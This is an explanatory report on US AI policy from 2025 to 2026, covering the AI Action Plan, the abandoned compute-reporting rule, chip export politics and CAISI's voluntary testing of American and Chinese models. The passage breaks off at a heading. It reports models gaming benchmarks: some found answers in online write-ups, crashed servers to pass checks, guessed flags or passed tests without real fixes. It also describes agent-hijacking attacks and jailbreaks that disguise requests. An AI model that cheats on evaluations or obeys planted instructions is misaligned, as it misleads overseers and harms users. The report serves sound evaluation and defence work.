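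Industry had reason to be pleased with the Plan in July 2025. Anthropic found that it matched the company's own priorities on federal use of AI and on removing regulatory barriers, according to Plushcap's summary of its response. Axios (2025) read the Plan as giving industry "the green light to move as rapidly as it wants". That was a fair reading of the text but too simple a forecast. In June 2026, after Anthropic's partners reported ways around the safeguards on its newest system, the administration used a temporary export control to restrict access by people who were not "US persons". A month later, in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, Whitford and Dress (2026) judged that the Plan's emphasis on security looked prescient, but that the White House had strayed from the Plan when handling security flaws and had left the market uncertain.

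## Why did model testing survive when reporting on training compute did not?

Executive Order 14110 gave the Biden administration two ways to learn about frontier models. The institute at NIST could test them if companies agreed, and the Commerce Department could make companies report the computing power, or "compute", used to train their models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and only the testing continued. Opponents of the reporting requirement often argued that it would help China catch up, but reporting was also compulsory, and the requirement was unfinished and legally disputed.

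### What companies had to report

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train a model. More compute usually produces a more capable model, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts, so officials can use it to pick out powerful models before anyone can test them. Biden's order set the reporting threshold at 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion), or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also covered large computing clusters, which Commerce later proposed to define as machines networked at more than 300 gigabits per second that can in theory perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Running at 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would finish a 10^26-operation training run in about twelve days.

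The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule, which the Federal Register (2024) printed. Every quarter, companies would have notified the bureau of any training run or cluster above the main thresholds, including plans for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them. The questions had to cover:

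- current and planned training, and how the company protected it from sophisticated attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run a copy of it) and how they guarded them
- the results of the company's red-team tests, and what it had done in response
- anything else that bore on the model's safety and reliability or on national security.

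The reporting requirement would not have made companies seek permission to train a model. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which, according to the Congressional Research Service, gives the president broad powers to compel or encourage industry in the interest of national security. One section lets the government demand information to study whether American industry can support the country's defence. The bureau reasoned that military suppliers would build on frontier models, so the government needed to know who was making them, how reliable they were and whether they were safe from theft. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use such models to develop weapons.

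The requirement to report training compute had a national-security justification at least as detailed as the one Trump's officials later gave for testing, so such a justification was evidently not enough to save a policy.

Some researchers thought the proposed rule was too narrow. In its *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, IAPS asked for a voluntary channel so that company staff and outsiders could report too. The rule was still a proposal in mid-November 2024, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and Commerce did not finalize it. The table compares reporting with testing as they stood when Trump took office.

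| | Reporting duty | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
| Basis | Defense Production Act, on Biden's instruction | Agreements with developers |
| What the government learned | Training plans, clusters, security of weights, companies' own test results | What a model could do and how well its safeguards held |
| Earliest point | Up to six months before training | Once there was a model to test |
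| State in January 2025 | One survey and an unfinished rule | A working office, two agreements and two published exercises |

### The attack on reporting

The campaign against reporting began well before the 2024 election. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden's AI order* (2024), which reproduces the opening of a Politico story, describes technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists attacking Biden's use of emergency powers in January 2024. The House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) is the transcript of a House subcommittee hearing held two months later.

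Its chairwoman, Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, argued that the Defense Production Act was for wars and emergencies, and that since AI was not going away, powers based on an AI emergency would never end. Twenty state attorneys general had also written to Commerce, arguing that the act let the government encourage production but not act as gatekeeper to a new technology. Mace also worried about "the risk that we relinquish our current lead in AI to China". She thought that having to hand over sensitive data could scare off innovators or drive them abroad, and she feared that the data would give foreign hackers a "target list", a phrase she took from John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution.

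Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told the same hearing that the country should not "shoot itself in the foot" as it began a technological race with China. Gerald Connolly, a Democrat, replied by quoting the line "Brakes help you drive faster" from Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in responsible AI at Harvard.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, went further that July. In remarks the committee published as *Sen. Cruz*, he said China was happy to let Congress do the work of "handicapping the American AI industry for it". He accused large AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products to win rules that would shield them from competitors. He also objected to "a new bureaucracy" for AI, an objection that applies to a government testing office as much as to reporting. Accelerationists who shared his view had little reason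 to keep the institute.

### Controls abroad, freedom at home

A China hawk can combine the objection to domestic duties with support for chip controls and still find a place for testing. The argument goes like this:

1. The United States leads China in AI, and losing that lead would endanger its security.
2. Training frontier models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can supply, so limits on chip sales slow China down.
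3. Duties on American developers slow the United States down and give away part of the lead.
4. The government still needs to know what the most capable models can do, and voluntary tests tell it at little cost.
5. It should therefore restrict sales abroad, impose few duties at home and test models by agreement.

Mace and Cruz argued against domestic requirements, while Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican who used to chair the House Foreign Affairs Committee, argued for export controls. "We are arming China by selling these chips," he told Fox News, as quoted in RadarOnline's *Republican Congressman Sounds Alarm Over Trump's Nvidia Chip Sales* (2026). The Action Plan combined the two positions by pairing compulsory export controls with voluntary testing.

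The weakest part is the claim that reporting would have slowed American companies. The bureau estimated that the rule would cover no more than 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, which for 15 companies is about two months of one person's work each. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to build, and only five to ten American firms build them. Testing isn't obviously less of a burden, since a company has to give the government access to a model, often before its release, and have its engineers work on whatever the testers find.

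Samuel Hammond similarly described using compute thresholds to select companies for safety testing and disclosure "as light-touch and well-targeted as it gets" in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Ninety-five theses on AI*. He also thought the Defense Production Act was an appropriate tool, because keeping the option open would be prudent even if dangerous capabilities turned out to be far off. Hammond favours deregulation across most of the economy, so his support is unlikely to reflect a general preference for regulation.

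The bureau's estimate counted hours of paperwork but left out what opponents feared most, a leak of training plans or cluster locations, which could do far more damage. The bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and was still asking the public how to store it. Its questions were also open-ended, and a later government could use a register of large training runs as a starting point for licensing them. These are reasonable objections to compelling companies to report, but they don't show that the reports themselves would have slowed anyone down.

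### What tests cannot tell the government

Voluntary tests are a good substitute for reporting only if they give the government much the same information. Some of that information is available elsewhere. The bureau relied on a public tally by Epoch AI, a research organisation, when it judged that its threshold was above all or virtually all models then in use. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois now have frontier safety laws, and the European Union's AI Act also contains a compute threshold.

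After a company releases a model, outsiders can estimate how much compute went into it, but they can't see what the company plans to train next or read its unpublished test results. CAISI's testers have a similar problem because they have no list of training runs that would show what they might be missing. In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, the campaign group that had welcomed CAISI, proposed making companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, writes that this would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work.

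China hawks who support chip controls have a reason to want developers to report at least how they protect their model weights. The controls make it harder for a Chinese company to train a frontier model, but a company that steals an American model's weights can skip the training. The proposed rule would have required this reporting, and the bureau listed theft by foreign adversaries among its concerns. Testing what a model can do doesn't show how well its developer guards it.

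### Hawks who want rules at home

Some hawks do want binding rules for American developers. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, supports mandatory testing. He and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have also proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

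Hawks are also willing to regulate American companies to counter China. A Lawfare article argues that some of the best ways to compete with China add rules, such as the Chip Security Act, proposed by Republican Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas. The act would require location tracking for advanced chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had called such tracking untested and possibly infeasible.

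Hawley and Cotton show that someone can want to beat China without favoring light regulation at home. Their views explain less about what happened in 2025, because neither made the administration's decisions. The argument for freedom at home could still have persuaded the officials who did, even if other hawks rejected it.

### Simpler explanations

The outcome fits industry's preferences. Industry advocates opposed compulsory reporting, as AllSides noted, while OpenAI asked in March 2025 for the institute to become companies' "front door" to the government. By autumn 2026 Anthropic was circulating a draft federal bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the bill would require the largest developers to test their models and report major safety incidents to Commerce. It would also override some state laws, and only Commerce could ask a federal judge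 to halt a model. For a large developer, one federal overseer with narrow powers is easier to deal with than many states.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) notes, however, that some AI laboratories had supported compute thresholds, and Anthropic's draft contains duties of its own. What companies wanted therefore better explains why testing survived than why reporting did not.

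Testing was also harder to end. Revoking Biden's order was enough to stall the unfinished reporting rule, whereas ending testing would have meant closing an office and abandoning agreements that two leading companies valued. Testing was also voluntary, so opponents had no legal case like the one the attorneys general made against reporting.

But inertia does not protect a policy that officials actively dislike. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set conditions for exporting advanced chips worldwide and, unlike the reporting rule, was final. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would not enforce the rule because it "would have stifled American innovation". A year later, after a decision by Congress's auditors, the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. Officials who could set aside a final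 rule could also have closed a small testing office, so they must at least have been content to keep it.

The institute's change of name explains the least. Trump revoked the reporting duty more than four months before the institute became CAISI, and the institute survived that period under its old name. Dropping "safety" from the name may have made the office easier for Republicans to defend afterwards. A similar change couldn't have helped the reporting rule, because Commerce had already written it in terms of national defence.

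The evidence suggests that testing survived mainly because it was voluntary, while reporting was mandatory. Industry lobbyists opposed the reporting requirement, and the new administration had almost nothing to lose by dropping it. The argument about China helped opponents of reporting make their case, but the outcome would probably have been the same without it.

### Who leads the coalition?

The administration was mostly lenient on chips up to the autumn of 2026, which suggests that China hawks were not directing policy. In 2025 Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones for advanced chips. Nvidia lobbied to remove it from the annual defence bill, with White House support, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. That December, after months of lobbying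 by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a planned rule on worldwide access to AI chips and gave no reason, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US Commerce Department withdraws planned rule on AI chip exports*.

By 11 May 2026, Commerce had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. Lau and colleagues report that these included 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had stopped H200 shipments to China. The approvals show what the administration was willing to sell, but little about how much computing power China gained.

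Trump did repeatedly support keeping Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation ahead of the H200, out of China. On 16 November 2026 Commerce also moved against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Eastland reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it to do so, so some of the pressure for controls came from within the administration.

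The harder push came from Congress, after a scandal. In late October, the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and major Nvidia customer, was a Chinese intelligence asset close to Huang. Megaspeed already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang resigned on 12 November and returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied Nvidia's board. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, sees a growing consensus for limiting chip sales to China.

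By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include three bills in the defence package, which had not yet passed. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-level chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to them. The Chip Security Act would require tracking of exported chips, and the Match Act would press allies to limit sales of chipmaking equipment. The administration gave technical feedback on the bills but had not endorsed them as of November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act is closer to Trump's position than the fight over it suggests, because its ban starts at the Blackwell, which he already opposed selling.

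The alliance behind these bills differs from the one that sets domestic AI policy. Banks's main partner on the AI Overwatch Act is Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat. Democrats won control of both houses in November, and Crowell & Moring expects the new majorities to press for safety rules on frontier models, so some of the strongest supporters of export controls will also want domestic safety rules.

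Within the administration, accelerationists have had more influence than hawks over both reporting and chip sales. They removed the reporting requirement and loosened chip sales, while hawks shaped the Action Plan's language and won some later restrictions. Voluntary testing suits both groups because hawks learn something about China's abilities and the tests cannot delay an American release. Safety advocates get some outside scrutiny of American models, though less than they want. More influence for the hawks would not by itself bring reporting back. The three chip bills put new burdens on companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment, but none would require American developers to report training runs.

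## How does CAISI test a model, and on what terms do companies take part?

Testing begins with an agreement. For the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, NIST used memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which usually record what two parties intend to do without creating duties that a court would enforce. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements, but they still seem to be MOUs. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), a spokesperson described the partnerships as ongoing and said they "reflect updated MOUs".

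On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI but did not say what legal form they took. They are most likely memorandums, but CAISI can use other forms. NIST also lists a research and development agreement, a type of contract that federal laboratories use for joint work, between CAISI and the nonprofit OpenMined.

CAISI did not say which clauses it changed in the two older agreements, but according to its summary of their purpose, they now also support testing in classified settings and help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". Assessing that competition was one of the tasks Lutnick added in June 2025.

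A company would care a great deal about what the government may do with its test results. Another NIST programme, ARIA, tests dialogue systems that outsiders submit, and its terms are public. In the *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement Reference*, NIST promises not to use ARIA for "operational, oversight, reporting, or certification purposes". CAISI mentioned no such promise when it announced its own agreements. Such a promise would prevent regulators from relying on the tests, but without one, a company that shares an alarming model is trusting the government not to use the results against it.

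### What a company gives and gets

A company gives CAISI early access to its models, often in versions never released to the public, along with documents and its engineers' time. In return, it gets a main point of contact in the government and free help from people who know things it can't easily learn itself, such as how foreign intelligence services attack computer systems. It can also tell customers that outside experts have examined its product, but it does not get a certificate that the model is safe.

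OpenAI evidently thinks the exchange is worthwhile. In June 2026 it called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities, and it talked with administration officials about preserving the centre's power, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story reprinted by Hindustan Times.

CAISI has not announced a procedure or notice period for leaving an agreement. Since participation is voluntary, a company can presumably withdraw. It could also keep the agreement and hold back a single model. Anthropic did this in Britain in September 2026, when it declined to give the UK AI Security Institute its Mythos 5.1 model before release, although it had given American bodies access. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee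 chair that his staff were still talking to Anthropic every day.

### One model's path through testing

Together, CAISI's announcements, the companies' accounts and the 2024 exercises cover most stages of a pre-deployment evaluation, but leave gaps at every stage.

The developer first gives CAISI access to the model. In May 2026, CAISI did not announce a minimum testing period or explain whether the model runs on the company's computers or the government's. A short test can make a model look weaker than it is, as the 2024 testers warned.

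CAISI says developers "frequently" supply versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. A model that refuses to write attack code will fail a cyber test even if it has the skill, so the test won't show what it could do for someone who got past the refusals. Evaluators also need the protected version to test the safeguards themselves. Anthropic gave government testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack on an easy target and then refine it against harder ones. CAISI did not identify the developers that supply only protected models. A low score for one of those models could mean either that it lacked the skill or that it refused to use it.

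The testers then evaluate the model in several domains. OpenAI lists cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and unnamed "other national security-relevant domains". CAISI has not published a list of the domains it tests under the new agreements, so it is unclear whether it still tests models on AI development, as it did in 2024.

The agreements allow some tests to take place in classified settings. Checking whether a model gives accurate advice about a weapon requires knowing the correct answer, which may be secret. CAISI did not disclose how many classified tests it has run or how much companies learn about results their staff aren't cleared to read. Under Executive Order 14409, the National Security Agency also has its own classified benchmarks.

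Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. CAISI does not disclose which agencies worked on which model. The British institute used to test alongside the Americans, but by September 2026 it apparently had to wait for them to finish. ITPro, citing Politico, reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British until American officials had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The British institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, so the policy can delay British tests without preventing them.

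CAISI then tells the developer what it has found. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing and fixing that can repeat before a company decides whether to release a model. At Anthropic, government testers examined several successive versions of the same safeguards, so they could check at least some of the fixes. CAISI has not announced any requirement that developers respond to a finding, even a serious one.

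The last stage is publication, which shrank further in 2026. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing assessments of models while the government put the new executive order into effect, according to Hindustan Times. White House officials also told it to take down its announcement of the three May agreements. CAISI continued to test models internally. In November, AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* contrasted the lack of published results with car safety, where government researchers crash cars into walls and publish the data.

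Under the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August, neither companies nor the government must release results or even confirm that a company took part, CBS News reported. The public learned that Astra had been reviewed because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, chose to mention it. The administration has also declined to give key documents about the framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

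### Scoring a cyber benchmark

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that evaluators give to different models to compare their scores. One of the benchmarks CAISI uses for cyber is Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past hacking competitions. The score is the share of tasks solved, so each task is worth 2.5 percentage points. In the 2024 US cyber tests, for example, o1 scored 45% by solving 18 of the 40 tasks.

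CAISI also runs its own version of CVE-Bench, in which a model has to exploit a known flaw in a server's software. To succeed, the model must cause a particular effect, such as creating a certain file on the server, and a scoring program keeps checking for that effect. CAISI's version contains some private tasks, which a model is unlikely to have seen in training.

A score can overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. In late 2025 CAISI built a language-model tool to search the records of its past evaluations for cheating, and staff confirmed the successful cases by hand. According to NIST, GPT-5 solved Cybench challenges three times by finding the answer in write-ups that people had posted online, and o3 did so once. On CVE-Bench, several models caused the required effect without using the flaw they were supposed to exploit. GPT-4o, for example, flooded a server with data until it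 stopped responding. CAISI had also accidentally left the answer to one Cybench task in a file that the models could read.

A few such cases matter on a small benchmark. If GPT-5's three finds were on different tasks that it could not otherwise have solved, they would have added 7.5 points to its score in a single run. CAISI also examined 498 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. The model that most often passed the automated checks without properly fixing the problem was o4-mini, which did so on five tasks, or about 1% of the total.

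CAISI concluded that successful cheating was fairly rare on most of its benchmarks, though its tool may have missed some cases. Attempts to cheat were much more common. Every model in its Cybench records tried at least once to guess a flag, but none guessed correctly.

### Why testers try more than once

CAISI uses a different method to test whether an AI agent will obey someone other than its user. An agent that reads a person's email or browses websites may come across harmful instructions planted by an attacker. CAISI calls this kind of attack "agent hijacking". CAISI's predecessor institute first published its experiments in January 2025, and CAISI updated them that December in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

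The testers used AgentDojo, an open-source set of simulated settings, such as an office and a bank, from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, a user gives an agent a legitimate task, and the data the agent has to read contains a malicious instruction. The attack succeeds if the agent carries out that instruction. The testers added scenarios for risks that AgentDojo had not covered, such as stealing large amounts of a user's data.

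The agents ran on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted older attacks well. The strongest worked 11% of the time. American and British testers then wrote new attacks for this model, using some of the office tasks to develop them and reserving others for the test. The best new attack worked 81% of the time on the reserved tasks, so the model's resistance to known attacks was a poor guide to how it would cope with an attacker who studied it.

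The testers also took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25, because each extra attempt is another chance to succeed. If an attack works one time in ten, the chance that it fails twice in a row is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, so the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 19%. For a single-attempt success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

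| Success rate of one attempt | 2 attempts | 10 attempts | 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 10% | 22% |
| 10% | 19% | 65% | 93% |
| 57% | 82% | over 99% | over 99% |

CAISI's figure of 80% after 25 attempts is well below the 99% or more that the formula gives for an attack that succeeds 57% of the time on a single attempt. The formula assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, but the agent was much easier to hijack for some tasks than for others. If, for illustration, the agent always resisted in a fifth of cases and gave way 71% of the time in the rest, a single attempt would succeed in 57% of all cases (0.8 × 0.71). After 25 attempts, the attacker would have succeeded in almost all of the vulnerable cases, or about 80% of the total.

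An average also may not show how much damage each attack would do. The five tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's files and demanding a ransom. The file theft had a low success rate, but CAISI argued that developers should still take it seriously because the harm would be much greater.

The same arithmetic is why the 2024 cyber tests often allowed ten attempts. Scores are comparable only if the models had the same number of attempts, and the realistic number depends on the attacker. An attacker who can send thousands of emails to an agent gets many attempts, while an attacker whose first failure triggers an alarm may get only one.

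About a year after the first hijacking experiments, CAISI helped analyse a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models, and every model was hijacked at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. This is less alarming than it sounds, because there were so many attempts. If they had been spread evenly, each model would have faced about 19,000, and even a model that was hijacked once in 10,000 attempts would have had roughly an 85% chance of failing at least once. It is more useful to know that some models were hijacked far more often than others, and that the more capable ones were not always more secure. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models also tended to work on weaker ones, but the reverse was not true.

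### What the testers found in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts of their work with government testers on 12 September 2025. OpenAI said CAISI had found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which the company quickly fixed. CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with a hijacking attack, which worked about half the time. The testers used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. A team that checked only the software or only the model could easily have missed the attack.

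OpenAI's account of biological safeguard testing describes work by the British institute, not CAISI. Between May and August 2025, the institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses in the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI changed the products and their enforcement rules and retrained some of its filters. The institute judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

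Anthropic did not separate the work of the two governments. Before release, their testers examined its Constitutional Classifiers, a system for spotting and blocking jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. They found several ways to get harmful requests past the system, mostly by disguising them. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses and improved its detection of others. One was serious enough that the company restructured its safeguards instead of blocking that one attack. The testers had also recently built an automated system that produced an effective jailbreak, and Anthropic was still using it to improve its defences.

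Neither company reported its models' scores on the government's capability tests. Anthropic also gave no success rates, so outsiders cannot judge how serious its weaknesses were or how much the changes helped. NIST vouched for the accounts in general terms, describing them as reporting "concrete security improvements" that resulted from CAISI's work.

Both companies thought that long-term cooperation had been more productive than a single test before release, and the findings support this. The testers working with Anthropic had internal documents, could see how its filters scored each request and, in critical periods, had daily contact with its staff. This access helps testers find flaws quickly, but it makes their success weaker evidence of what an ordinary attacker could do. It also makes testing dependent on good relations with the company.

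### What "more than 40" evaluations means

By 5 May 2026 CAISI had completed "more than 40" evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements in August 2024.

It's unclear what CAISI counted. The word "such" follows a sentence about tests before release, assessments after release and "other research", so the number of pre-deployment evaluations could be well below 40. CAISI may also have counted a model more than once if it tested several versions. It gave no breakdown by company or subject, and did not disclose how long the evaluations took, how many found a serious problem or how many led a developer to change anything.

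Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results reveal much beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, a doctoral researcher at Stanford, said that evaluations become less accurate as systems become more complex, because a product with several interacting agents has many more sources of variation than a single model. CAISI has moved towards testing such products, as it did with ChatGPT Agent, so its newer evaluations may be harder to interpret than its early ones.

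Outsiders can check very little of this. NIST's list of the centre's publications, up to its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, includes reports on pre-deployment tests of only two American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. These are less than a twentieth of the total.

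## What has CAISI found in its published tests of Chinese models?

CAISI publishes little about the American models it tests, but it released at least five evaluations of Chinese models between September 2025 and July 2026, as the AI Action Plan had directed. They cover models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) and Z.ai (which makes GLM). All the models were open-weight or about to become so. Only the first evaluation covered capability, cost, security and censorship together.

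| Chinese models | Published | American models in the comparison | Capability benchmarks | Cost | Hijacking, jailbreaks or refusals | Censorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | GPT-5, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | 8 | No | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | 9 | Yes | No | No |
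| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | 9 | No | Yes | No |
| Kimi K3 (with the UK AI Security Institute) | July 2026 | Leading closed models | 2, both cyber | No | Refusals only | No |

### Capability

In the first evaluation, the best American model beat DeepSeek's best, V3.1, on almost every benchmark, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The gap was widest in cyber and software engineering, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.

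Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on V3.1. It solved 40% of the Cybench hacking challenges, the same as V3.1, while GPT-5 solved 73.5%. It was level with the American models in mathematics, scoring 93.1% on questions from the Stanford Math Tournament, a high-school competition, compared with 91.8% for GPT-5.

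DeepSeek V4 Pro, which came out in April 2026, was uneven in the same way. The table gives the scores that CAISI (2026) published.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (difficult hacking challenges) | 32% (estimated from a subset) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 74% | 73% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (rewriting a program in another language) | 44% | 41% | 60% | 78% |
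| FrontierScience (research and olympiad questions) | 74% | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 90% | 87% | 91% | 96% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 46% | No result | 63% | 79% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 90% | 92% | 100% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 93% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 92% | 94% | 99% |
| Combined score | 800 | 749 | 999 | 1260 |

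V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, but all four models scored at least 90%, so these tests no longer separate strong models. V4 Pro fell well behind on the hacking challenges, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. A developer could not easily have trained a model on the last two, because CAISI built PortBench itself and has kept it private, and only a few outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles CAISI used.

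CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) called GLM-5.2 "probably" the most capable open-weight model at its release in June, but the model scored 42% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3 within a week of its release, before Moonshot had published the weights. The model's hosting arrangements limited them to a few cyber tests. In ExploitBench, the model receives a version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with a known flaw, and has to build the most powerful attack it can. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. CAISI's earlier report on GLM-5.2 gave that model 21% on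 the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points between reports may mean little.

The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own if someone gave it a way in. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and the models were not penalized for setting off alarms.

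### Hijacking, jailbreaks and refusals

In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were 12 times more likely to follow a hijacker's instructions than those running on American frontier models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. NIST's announcement did not give the underlying rates, and a twelvefold difference matters much more if the American rate is 5% than if it is 0.1%. CAISI also found that, with a common jailbreak, R1-0528 answered 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

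GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking much better than DeepSeek's models had in 2025. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, chose the most effective for each situation, and never succeeded. It then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to a particular model. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The large gap found for DeepSeek's models in 2025 therefore did not hold for every later Chinese model.

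GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, and jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it to build a working attack in wording that was not openly malicious. It also answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. CAISI graded the biology answers for compliance and detail, but not for correctness, so the result cannot show whether GLM-5.2 would help someone make a pathogen.

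CAISI called these results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running an open-weight model on their own computers can remove its refusals. The developer also cannot recall downloaded copies if it later finds a weakness in the safeguards.

CAISI rated GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. This gives some support to the Action Plan's claim that American models preview what adversaries will have. If a four-month gap is typical, testing a new American model gives defenders a few months' warning before anyone can download a model with similar ability.

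### Political censorship

CAISI asked the DeepSeek models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS, a security news site, and counted how often the answers repeated inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives. NIST reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many of these narratives as the American models, though both rates were fairly low. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives rates of 5% for DeepSeek in English and 12% in Chinese, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

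The question's language mattered even more with Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese, 7% in English and few in Spanish or Arabic. CAISI had expanded its set of questions by then, so these figures are not comparable with DeepSeek's. An American company that tested the model only in English would miss most of the censorship. CAISI reported no censorship results for the three models it evaluated in 2026.

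### How CAISI estimates the lag

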